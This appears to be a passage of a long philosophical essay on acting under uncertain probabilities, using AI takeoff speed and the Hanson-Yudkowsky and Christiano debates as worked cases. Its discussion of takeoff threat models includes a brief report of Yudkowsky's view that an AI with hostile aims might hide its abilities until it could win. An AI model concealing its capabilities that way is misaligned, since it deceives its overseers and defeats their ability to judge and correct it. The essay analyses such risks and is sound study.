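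Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence is unlikely to change it much. Suppose two buyers both think that 10 per cent of a factory's parts are faulty. One has tested ten parts and found one faulty, and the other has tested 1,000 and found 100. Each then tests another part and finds it faulty. If both go by the share of faulty parts they have seen, the first buyer's estimate rises to about 18 per cent and the second's to only 10.1 per cent. The second buyer's original estimate was therefore much more resilient.

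Gregory Lewis recommends this way of speaking in his 2020 post "Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty". If your best guess is 0.37 but you are very unsure of it, you could give that number and add that you would expect an hour's thought to move it up or down by a factor of two. He thinks replacing it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" throws information away. He cites research on forecasting tournaments in which rounding good forecasters' predictions made them less accurate.

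The owner of the small firm made an estimate of this kind, guessing that a weekend's reading had a 1 in 4 chance of raising their credence from 0.10 to 0.30 and would otherwise lower it to about 0.03. A specialist might also say 0.10, but expect another weekend's reading to leave it between 0.09 and 0.11. Both should make the same decision about the precaution today, but only the owner has much reason to read before deciding. If both had instead said "0.01 to 0.40", nobody could have told from their answers which of them expected reading to change their credence much, or whether either should pay for the precaution.

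Lewis's proposal is therefore more useful than a range in most conversations. Joyce could still object that it requires more precision, since the person giving the probability now needs a number for takeoff and another for where reading might lead. Someone with no good basis for 0.10 probably has no good basis for "1 in 4" either. But they can offer both numbers as guesses, and a listener who knows they are guesses can still use them.

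A resilient credence can also be poorly founded. If Omar gives fast takeoff a probability of 0.50 and is sure that no useful evidence will ever turn up, he should expect his credence to stay there, even if he chose it only because he had no idea what else to pick. The specialist's 0.10 may be equally stable because of years of study. The friend would have to ask what each number is based on to tell them apart.

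## How to act while judgment is suspended

The owner of the small firm can suspend judgment about takeoff for years, but they have only until Saturday, when the offer closes, to buy the precaution. If they haven't replied by then, the firm goes without it.

Doing nothing is often not neutral, because its effects depend on rules that other people made earlier. In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, but it can generally release a new AI model without a licence. Officials who couldn't make up their minds about either would keep the medicine off the market and leave the AI model on it. Patients who needed the medicine and people harmed by the AI model would both have reason to object to the officials' inaction.

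### Three rules for choosing with a range

Suppose the owner can honestly say only that their credence in fast takeoff is between 0.01 and 0.40. Without the precaution, the expected loss is then between 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 units and 0.40 × 20 = 8 units. Taking the precaution means losing 1 unit, which falls within that range, so the owner needs a further rule to decide whether to take it.

One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised it in the 1980s. The expected loss without the precaution could be as high as 8, while buying it costs 1 at any credence, so under this rule the owner should buy. The owner would then be acting as if their credence were 0.40 and would pay almost 8 units for the precaution, which seems too cautious if the lower numbers in the range are just as reasonable. The rule doesn't always favour precautions,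 because a precaution can have a bad worst case too. If the firm had to hand its records to the supplier, and the chance of a leak costing 20 units were anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the worst case for buying would be 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11. That is more than 8, so the owner should go without.

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best by at least one credence in the range. The owner may buy the precaution, because that is best at 0.40, or go without it, because that is best at 0.01. As with Elga's bets, the rule can cause trouble over a series of choices. The owner might buy the precaution in January for 1 unit, then return it in February for a refund of 0.5. The rule allows both choices because each is best by some credence in the range (the refund is worth taking below 0.025). Together, though, they leave the owner half a unit poorer with no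 precaution, which is worse by every credence in the range than never buying it.

A third rule is to change things only when the change is better at every credence in the range. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of this kind. Under this rule, an owner without the precaution shouldn't buy it, because it isn't worth the price at a credence of 0.01. But if a previous owner signed a contract for the precaution that renews every year, an owner with the same evidence and the same price should keep paying, because cancelling is a mistake at 0.40. Anyone using this rule therefore needs a good reason to treat one of the options as the default.

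The owner could also compromise by giving some weight to the worst expected loss and the rest to the best one. Buying is then the better choice if the worst gets more than about 10 per cent of the weight. But choosing a weight amounts to choosing a single credence from the range (a weight of 10 per cent corresponds to a credence of about 0.05), and the owner said they didn't have one.

The choice of rule matters less when the stakes are higher. If a fast takeoff would cost the firm 200 units, the expected loss without the precaution runs from 2 to 80 units, so paying 1 unit for the precaution is worthwhile at every credence in the range. But if the bottom of the range were 0.00001, the lowest expected loss would be 0.002 units, and the precaution would no longer be worthwhile at every credence.

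| Loss if takeoff is fast | Range of credences | Expected loss without the precaution | Best worst case | Anything some credence supports | Act only if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 to 0.40 | 0.2 to 8 | Buy | Either | Don't buy |
| 200 | 0.01 to 0.40 | 2 to 80 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 200 | 0.00001 to 0.40 | 0.002 to 80 | Buy | Either | Don't buy |

The last column assumes that the owner doesn't already have the precaution.

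An estimate can drop from 0.01 to 0.00001 without an outlandish view of AI. If the argument for a fast takeoff has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.4 given the earlier ones, the probability that all five hold is about 0.01. If each step has a probability of 0.1 instead, the result is 0.00001. Much of the dispute about whether agnostics should take precautions is about how low their range of probabilities can reasonably extend.

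### From "we can't know" to "it will be fine"

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen supports pressing ahead with AI while staying agnostic about its effects. He argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would lead to, and that nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely.

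Cowen also expects people to become more pessimistic about AI the longer they discuss the future, because it is easy to describe how everything could be destroyed and hard to explain how a complicated world would hold together. If he is right, an owner who spent the weekend reading about takeoff should discount any worry they picked up. However, the adversarial collaboration described earlier doesn't support him, since eight weeks of discussion made neither group noticeably more worried.

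Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the earth. Having no idea what it was going to do would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander couldn't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible versions. The first is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume AI won't unless there is a strong argument that it will. But the answer depends on what we compare AI with. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture have not killed everyone, but a more intelligent human-like species has appeared about a dozen times, by Alexander's count, and wiped out its predecessor each time. The second version is that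 extinction is only one of a hundred things that could happen, so it has a 1 per cent chance. But anyone could lower that figure by inventing more scenarios, and nothing guarantees that they are equally likely. The third is that we should assume a danger has no chance of happening until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander says that doctors made this mistake early in the coronavirus pandemic, when they took a lack of studies as a reason to think the virus didn't spread between people.

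These are good objections to the arguments he considers, but he leaves out Cowen's main reason for going ahead. Cowen imagines someone asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain that it could land, and he answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, so the question is whether we get something in return for the upheaval. AI, in his view, could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership, while waiting might leave us with a version built by China. He sees no prospect of international cooperation to slow AI down.

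Cowen compares going ahead with AI to holding back, as he should, rather than inferring that AI is safe because its effects are unknown. But the comparison relies on forecasts about what AI will do for science, security and the balance of power, and he says nobody can make such forecasts about a radical technology. If agnosticism counts against the pessimists' predictions, it should count against his too. A commenter on LessWrong's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* adds that some dangers are easier to foresee than a technology's long-term effects. An engineer can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation.

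Alexander is wrong that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. As the example of three takeoff speeds showed, this can't work for every statement at once. His better point is that Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility" without saying whether this means 33 per cent (Alexander's own estimate), 5 to 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. An owner who would lose 200 units in a fast takeoff should buy the precaution at any probability above 0.5 per cent, which includes all of these figures.

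Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some of it through a grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He can consistently fund research but oppose a halt, since a small chance of a large loss can justify a cheap precaution without justifying an expensive one. With a credence of 0.01 and a possible loss of 200, the owner should pay up to 2 units, but not 50. Cowen therefore needs an argument that a halt would sacrifice too much, and uncertainty alone can't provide one.

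### How low can the bottom of the range go?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell is also agnostic about existential risk, but he concludes that society should spend more than a token amount on studying and reducing it. He notes that one could estimate the risk from the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, or from the apparent absence of other civilisations in the galaxy, which might mean that most of them destroy themselves. One could also defer to experts or assess the arguments directly. Chappell doesn't know which approach is best, so he spreads his credence over them.

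Spreading credence across different approaches makes very low estimates hard to sustain. Suppose someone has 90 per cent confidence in an approach that puts the risk of catastrophe this century at one in a million, and 10 per cent in an approach that puts it at 5 per cent. Their overall credence should be 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5 per cent. It would be about the same if the first approach had put the risk at zero. Chappell thinks anything from roughly 0.1 to 5 per cent is reasonable and leans towards 1 per cent, though he admits that he made these numbers up.

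He compares this with living near a nuclear power station. He would put the chance of a disaster there in his lifetime at less than one in a thousand, and would still want the station to employ safety engineers. He thinks spending only 0.001 per cent of the world's resources on existential risk would be imprudent, though he isn't asking anyone to spend 99.9 per cent. He could imagine an argument that lowered his estimate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but not one that undermined every approach enough to make him stop worrying.

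The same reasoning would raise the bottom of the owner's range. Suppose one way of thinking about takeoff leads to a credence of 0.40 and another to almost zero. To end up at 0.00001, the owner would have to give the first less than 1/40,000 of the weight. An owner who can't say exactly how much weight it deserves may still be sure that it deserves at least 1/80. That puts the credence at 0.005 or higher, which is enough to justify buying the precaution against a loss of 200.

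Chappell (2025) turned this into a general principle in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He draws on work by Toby Ord and colleagues, who pointed out that when an argument gives a tiny probability for a disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and the risk in those cases is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Chappell concludes that to set a risk aside, one must show that there is almost no chance the stakes are high, not just that they are probably low, unless an equally credible possibility on the other side cancels them out.

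Chappell was writing about longtermism, the view that we should give high priority to improving the far future. David Thorstad, the critic of fast-takeoff arguments mentioned earlier, had argued that the case for longtermism relies on a "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that the risk of extinction is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk were 20 per cent in every century, humanity would last only four more centuries on average, so preventing one disaster would not gain much time. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 a century once the present danger had passed, the survivors could expect about 10,000 centuries. Even a 1 per cent credence in that would add about 100 centuries to the expected length of the future, and the credence would have to be below 0.04 per cent to add fewer than four. Chappell therefore thought it wasn't enough for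 Thorstad to call the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive.

Thorstad replied in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (December 2025). He calls Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit" because it gives an implausible claim a probability large enough to matter without providing much new evidence for it. His first objection is that anyone can keep naming extreme possibilities. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God is a good reason to believe, and critics answered that a different god might punish believers. Thorstad similarly imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He says we should respond to this hypothesis by arguing that it is implausible, rather than by thinking up an equally good future to offset it.

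Thorstad also argues that extreme hypotheses must mostly have tiny probabilities. If only one of them can be true, no more than 100 can have a probability of 1 per cent each, and there are far more than 100 ways to describe the next million years. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis claims that the risk is now perhaps 10 to 20 per cent a century, that it will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

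His last objection is that small chances multiply. If an argument depends on five doubtful assumptions and its defenders claim only a 1 per cent chance for each, given the others, the chance that all five hold is one in 10 billion. With eight, the chance is 10⁻¹⁶. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested that people may ignore probabilities below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so even someone with such a low threshold could ignore a chance of 10⁻¹⁶.

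In the comments, Chappell answered that he had been explaining how expected value works and hadn't tried to prove that the time of perils has any particular probability. He finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. His more important point is that neither side may treat its own starting assumptions as justified and the other's as unjustified until proven, so anyone who wants to change the other's mind has to offer an argument. Thorstad treats a tiny probability as the default and asks his opponents for extensive arguments before he will raise it. But Chappell finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extremely implausible. For example, he reads Thorstad as assuming that people couldn't settle other star systems within the next two thousand years.

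Another commenter, David Mathers, argued that people generally don't want humanity to die out, so they can be expected to keep trying to reduce the risk, whereas nobody has a lasting desire to make everyone listen to carols. Thorstad said he doesn't publish a probability for the time of perils because his arguments don't establish one, and he prefers to let readers judge how weak the opposing arguments are. That is a reasonable way to write a philosophy paper, but it leaves open whether the probability is low enough to defeat the argument he is criticising.

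Chappell is right that both sides have to justify their starting points. An owner who gives fast takeoff a credence of 0.00001 is claiming that if they judged 100,000 such possibilities equally unlikely, only about one would happen. Nobody has shown that kind of reliability on questions about new technology. Thorstad's reasons for assigning tiny probabilities also apply better to a detailed claim about the next million years than to a claim about how quickly AI will improve, which serious people have defended at length and others have criticised.

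But Chappell's principle doesn't bring the owner's credence back to 0.01 either. Suppose the owner's own reasoning leads to 0.00001, and they give a 1 per cent chance to the view that this reasoning is badly wrong and the right figure is 0.10. Their credence should rise to about 0.001, a hundred times their original figure. With 200 units at stake, the expected loss would still be only 0.2, so the precaution wouldn't be worth 1 unit. To justify it, the owner would need to give the other view about a 5 per cent chance, and whether it deserves that much depends on the arguments about takeoff.

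### Policies that don't depend on the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments shouldn't base policy on probability estimates of AI existential risk at all. One reason they give, in the 2024 AI as Normal Technology article *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is the lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

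They argue, using a thought experiment, that track records can't settle the matter either. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another does the same but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance that the first forecaster's total score comes out ahead, you would need about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another. The owner therefore can't use a forecaster's past scores to decide whether the bottom of the range should be 0.01 or 0.00001.

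Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They thought that, if anything, superforecasters deserved more trust than AI experts. The experts' better results on the tournament's first questions about AI, described earlier, count against this but provide very little evidence about forecasts of rare disasters.

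Their case also rests on the political principle that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the release of certain AI models has to justify the ban to the people who would have used them, and an unexplained estimate of 10 per cent doesn't do that. The principle doesn't apply to the owner, who is spending their own money, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

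Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy. Chappell similarly objects that people who refuse to use numbers give the risk no weight in practice, although we can often know that some figure above zero would be better than zero, even if we can't say which.

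Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They expand on this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), recommending policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and requirements to report accidents. They also want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, including adversarial collaborations.

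"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on publishing models. The paper argues that this precaution would be very hard to enforce and could make things worse, because many applications would then rely on the same few models and share their weaknesses.

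In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor again prefer resilience to restrictions on what companies may release. According to Downes, who disagrees with them, they object that extraordinary measures restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. The first objection is weaker for extinction than for most dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in 2024 that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, it may be too late.

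Aryeh Englander raised the main difficulty with their test in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. If nobody knows how large the risk is, he asked, shouldn't policies also help if it is high? He also asked how the two could be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk. Checking that a policy does some good when the risk is negligible is like checking it against the bottom of the owner's range. A policy can pass that check and still be far too weak if the true risk is near the top. Rejecting restrictions because they fail that check means following the third rule, with unrestricted development as the default. The principle about freedom is a reason to choose that default, but it doesn't make it safe.

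Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that some of their proposals are a gamble. Promoting competition and the open release of models would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting both cautiously and being ready to change course. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several assumptions behind this advice, including that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress and that people could control advanced AI well enough without aligning it.

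Other researchers recommend measures that would keep a government's options open. The Institute for Law & AI bases its case partly on the assumptions that AI might transform the world within ten years and that nobody knows which risks it would bring. *Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting, although delay also has risks. An owner could also keep an option open, for example by paying the supplier a fee of 0.1 units to hold the offer. The owner could then buy the precaution for 1 unit if there are signs that a fast takeoff is beginning.

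| Plan | Expected cost at a credence of 0.01 | Expected cost at a credence of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 1 | 1 |
| Go without | 0.2 | 8 |
| Pay to wait, if fast takeoffs always give warning in time | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Pay to wait, if only half of them do | 0.205 | 4.3 |

If a fast takeoff always gives warning in time and there are no false alarms, paying to wait is the best plan at every credence in the range, and the owner doesn't need a precise probability or a special rule. If only half of fast takeoffs give warning, paying to wait is slightly worse than going without at the lowest credence in the range and much worse than buying now at the highest. Waiting for clearer evidence is therefore least reliable against the danger that worries people most, an AI that improves too quickly for anyone to react.

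### When nobody knows whether an action helps or harms

So far, the owner has known that the precaution would help if takeoff were fast. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, argues that people who care about all the consequences of their actions, however distant, often don't know even that. A law that slows AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also affect which countries lead, what later AI systems are like, and who lives over the next million years. We are unaware of many of its possible consequences and have only a vague idea of others. DiGiovanni argues that this leaves it undetermined whether the law would do more good than harm in expectation.

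Philosophers call this cluelessness. Chappell discusses a simpler version from Amanda Askell and Sven Neth, who argue that the effects of our actions become harder to predict the further ahead we look, until we are completely clueless about the far future. He replies that this is only one view of our situation, and that on other views we are uncertain but still have some idea what tends to be good. Most people would be surprised if a global nuclear war turned out to improve the far future, or if good government made it worse, and hardly anyone thinks we should expect such reversals. He argues that if the clueless view doesn't favour either side and another credible view favours good government, we should follow the other view.

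DiGiovanni replied in a comment under the same essay that this may work against someone who thinks the unknown effects cancel out exactly, but not against someone with imprecise expectations. If a law's expected long-run value is exactly zero, a guaranteed extra benefit of 10 units would settle the matter in its favour. If the expected value instead ranges from −1,000 to +1,000, the same benefit only shifts the range to between −990 and +1,010, which still includes both negative and positive values and so doesn't settle the matter.

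Mixing the two views has a similar result. If the owner of a large foundation gives half their credence to a view on which the law is worth +10 and half to the clueless view, the overall range is −495 to +505. At 90 per cent confidence in the first view, the range is still −91 to +109. For Chappell's reply to succeed at equal credences, the law would have to be worth more than 1,000 on the first view. So even if common sense is probably right about which actions help, the reply fails unless their benefits are also large compared with everything we might be missing.

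DiGiovanni's answer is convincing if the range is that wide, but he also needs to justify the width. Our inability to list every consequence doesn't show whether the range should be −1,000 to +1,000 or −5 to +5, and with the narrower range the benefit of 10 would outweigh even the worst case. Chappell could say that our experience of wars and bad governments gives us some reason to prefer narrower ranges. DiGiovanni could answer that this experience covers a few thousand years on one planet and is a poor guide to a future with very different minds in it. For effects millions of years away, DiGiovanni's argument seems stronger.

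His argument has much less force for people whose aims concern the near future. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argue that reducing the risk of human extinction passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even if the test counts only the interests of people alive today. The owner of the small firm cares whether it survives the next few years. If the precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 200, its effects in the year 1,000,000 give the owner no reason not to buy it.

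## The speed of AI takeoff as a worked case

The owner of the small firm could spend their free weekend reading the debate that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began on a blog in 2008. The collected volume has about 200,000 words, which would take about 14 hours to read at 240 words a minute. It includes a 56-page summary that would take about an hour.

### One mind or many small improvements

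Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", in which a single AI would become far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours, and able to produce technology that would have taken people decades. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, collects the passages where he explained why. He thought that perhaps only about ten insights separated the AI of the time from a superhuman one, and that hardware mattered much less. He guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a human one. If so, an AI in a basement could redesign itself repeatedly before anyone noticed, because it wouldn't need to buy more computers.

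In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2013) recalls an illustration that Yudkowsky published as a teenager in 1996. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AIs running on those computers take over the research. After two years the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the speed would be infinite.

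By 2008 Yudkowsky had distanced himself from this argument, partly because nobody can assume that hardware will keep improving at the old rate. But suppose we change it slightly, so that each doubling requires *r* times as much work as the one before and therefore takes *r*/2 times as long. If *r* is 1.5, infinitely many doublings still fit into eight years. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes two years forever. If *r* is 3, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down. So an AI that improves itself might cause an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which is what the debate is about.

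In the posts that open his volume with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools until it can take over most industries. He thought such improvements usually become harder quickly. Tools have always helped people improve other tools, but he counted at most three bursts of this kind in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

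Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have ever made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He expected AI to develop the same way, with many projects copying and trading with one another and growing together.

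Hanson also extrapolated from past growth. According to Häggström, he found that the world economy had grown at a mostly constant rate, with sudden jumps when the modern human brain, farming and industry appeared. He tried to predict a fourth jump from the size and timing of these three, and expected it to come from software copies of human brains. Häggström found this unconvincing because there were so few jumps to learn from and little explanation of why the pattern should continue.

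Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, and that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Häggström tested this reply with the example of a word processor. If writing takes 2 per cent of research time, a perfect word processor could make research only about 2 per cent faster. If an AI could instantly do 90 per cent of the work, research would go ten times as fast, but the remaining 10 per cent would then limit any further speedup. The AI might find ways to speed up that part too, but Häggström wondered why word processors hadn't done the same, and he wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had answered this.

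### Scoring the debate fifteen years later

The 2023 retrospective examines whether Hanson or Yudkowsky made better predictions. Its reviewer searched the volume for claims on which strong evidence had since emerged, mostly choosing ones that either man had repeated. For each claim, the reviewer asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

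| Yudkowsky's side of the prediction | Who did better | The reviewer's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entering facts by hand, as the Cyc project does, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Modern AI has no need of Cyc |
| AI will arrive before software copies of brains | Yudkowsky | AI is well on its way, and brain copies look as distant as in 2008 |
| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson | Developers routinely reuse parts of trained networks |
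| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson | Most projects now use similar designs |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress since 2012 has depended on huge increases in computing power |
| A good design matters more than accumulated human knowledge | Unclear | One program mastered the game of Go without human examples, but language models learn from human writing |

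The reviewer concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", though one could argue for anything from a draw to a clear Hanson win. The reviewer also drew a lesson about method from the contrast between the two. Hanson relied on general ideas from economics that had already worked elsewhere, such as the tendency of competing designs to converge. Yudkowsky relied more on his own interpretation of how human brains evolved, and his predictions about computing power mostly failed.

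One person chose these predictions and scored them, and readers disputed several of the scores. Some thought Yudkowsky had been right about sharing, because companies mostly train each new language model from scratch. Others replied that researchers can combine networks in several ways and can teach one model using another's output. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's claim about improvements referred to an AI's learned ways of thinking, not the design of the network, and had held up. Another thought the only clear results were that Yudkowsky was right that AI would come fairly soon and be very general, and that Hanson was right that it would take enormous computing power and investment, with large projects selling their output to the world.

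These disputes matter because the result was close. Suppose that whichever of the two was right about takeoff had a 60 per cent chance of also being right on each of the first five predictions. Hanson's 3–2 lead would then favour his view by 1.5 to 1, and would lower a credence of 0.10 in fast takeoff to about 0.07. If the commenters are right about sharing, Yudkowsky leads 3–2 and the credence should instead rise from 0.10 to about 0.14. The 60 per cent is invented, but a much higher figure would be hard to justify, because the predictions are about conditions that would make a sudden takeoff in one place more or less likely, not about takeoff itself.

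### What should a reader have believed in 2013?

Häggström read the whole volume in the year it came out. When he asked himself who was right, his answer was "I don't know". He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book, but thought both debaters might be badly wrong about the future.

That last thought has held up best. Large companies built the most capable systems by using enormous amounts of computing power to train fairly simple, general networks on human writing. Yudkowsky had expected clever algorithms on modest hardware. Hanson had thought brain copies slightly more likely to come first, and he admired Cyc. A reader in 2013 who divided all their credence between these two views would have given none to what happened.

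The reader could have relied more on what Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about. Both thought machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive within the century, and neither claimed to know the decade. The reader could also have kept the debate's conditional claims. If AI needs a lot of hardware to become more capable, takeoff will probably be slower and easier to notice. If competitors can copy one another's improvements, no single project is likely to get far ahead. These claims are still useful, and a reader can accept them without deciding who was right.

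Nobody yet knows whether Häggström was right to lean towards Yudkowsky, because there has been no takeoff. A reader could probably have reached a similar position in much less than 14 hours by reading the 56-page summary instead. Häggström calls the summary competent and fair, and complains only that it adds very little to the debate, so it should suit someone who hasn't read the original exchange.

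### Christiano's definition and Yudkowsky's objection

The safety researcher Paul Christiano later became the main defender of a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that people usually learn to build a slightly worse version of something before they build the best one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. He therefore defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

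Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that output now doubles about every 25 years, or roughly 3 per cent growth a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. If output grew by 10, 15, 25 and 35 per cent in successive years and then doubled in the fifth, takeoff would be slow, because output would have more than doubled over the first four years. If it grew by 3, 3, 10 and 40 per cent before doubling in the fifth, takeoff would be fast, although people would have had about two years of obvious warning.

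Christiano's definition of "fast" is much broader than the usual one. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom reserves the word for takeoffs lasting minutes to days, and calls those lasting months or years "moderate". Christiano, a gradualist, still gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance under his broader definition. Someone who gives 0.10 to a takeoff lasting days or weeks may not disagree with him. Before adopting his number, the owner would have to decide whether the precaution is for a takeoff that lasts a week or one that lasts two years.

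In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would happen just before AI became extremely capable. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so research would speed up in stages and people would see it happening. Yudkowsky answered that a feedback loop can change suddenly even if its parts change gradually. In a nuclear reactor, if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations, but if the average is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

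The comparison shows why a small change can matter, but how well it applies to AI depends on how long each generation lasts. Neutrons go through thousands of generations in much less than a second. If each new generation of AI took a month, 10,000 of them would take more than 800 years. A loop just strong enough to sustain growth would therefore cause a sudden takeoff only if the generations were very short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also treats generation time as pivotal, and finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

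Yudkowsky thinks intelligent machines would shorten the time between generations of computer chips. He imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and doubts they would need another year and a half to design the next chips. Alexander accepts the general point but adds that at such speeds something other than thinking would probably limit progress.

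Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what human evolution shows. The difference between human and chimpanzee brains isn't much larger than the difference between chimpanzee and monkey brains, but only humans built nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky inferred that a modest change in a mind can suddenly make it far more powerful. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. He expected AI companies to find such improvements early, because they are trying to make their products useful. Alexander found this convincing enough to put little weight on the chimpanzee comparison.

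Christiano's measure has a problem too, because someone who watches only world output could miss the approach of the kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky fears. Yudkowsky pointed out that regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy for years, and that an AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities until it could win. In either case, economic growth could look normal until very late, even if the AI had improved gradually.

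Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find predictions that would show whose view was better. Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by sudden catastrophe, so their predictions for most years were the same. They eventually bet on whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. If Yudkowsky's general view had made this 1.5 times as likely as Christiano's did, a credence of 0.10 in Yudkowsky's view should rise to about 0.14. Even that may be too much, because a mathematics competition is only loosely connected to the speed of takeoff.

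### Measuring the feedback loop in 2026

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, so economists can try to estimate how strong the loop is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it happens in their model if:

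(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this term at 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, so they set the last term at 6.5. The middle term therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

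If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, 6.5 points would multiply it by about 2.5, which is close to the 2.7 needed to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. If each point raises it by 9 per cent, 6.5 points would multiply it by only about 1.75, and progress would slow down unless companies kept adding researchers and computers.

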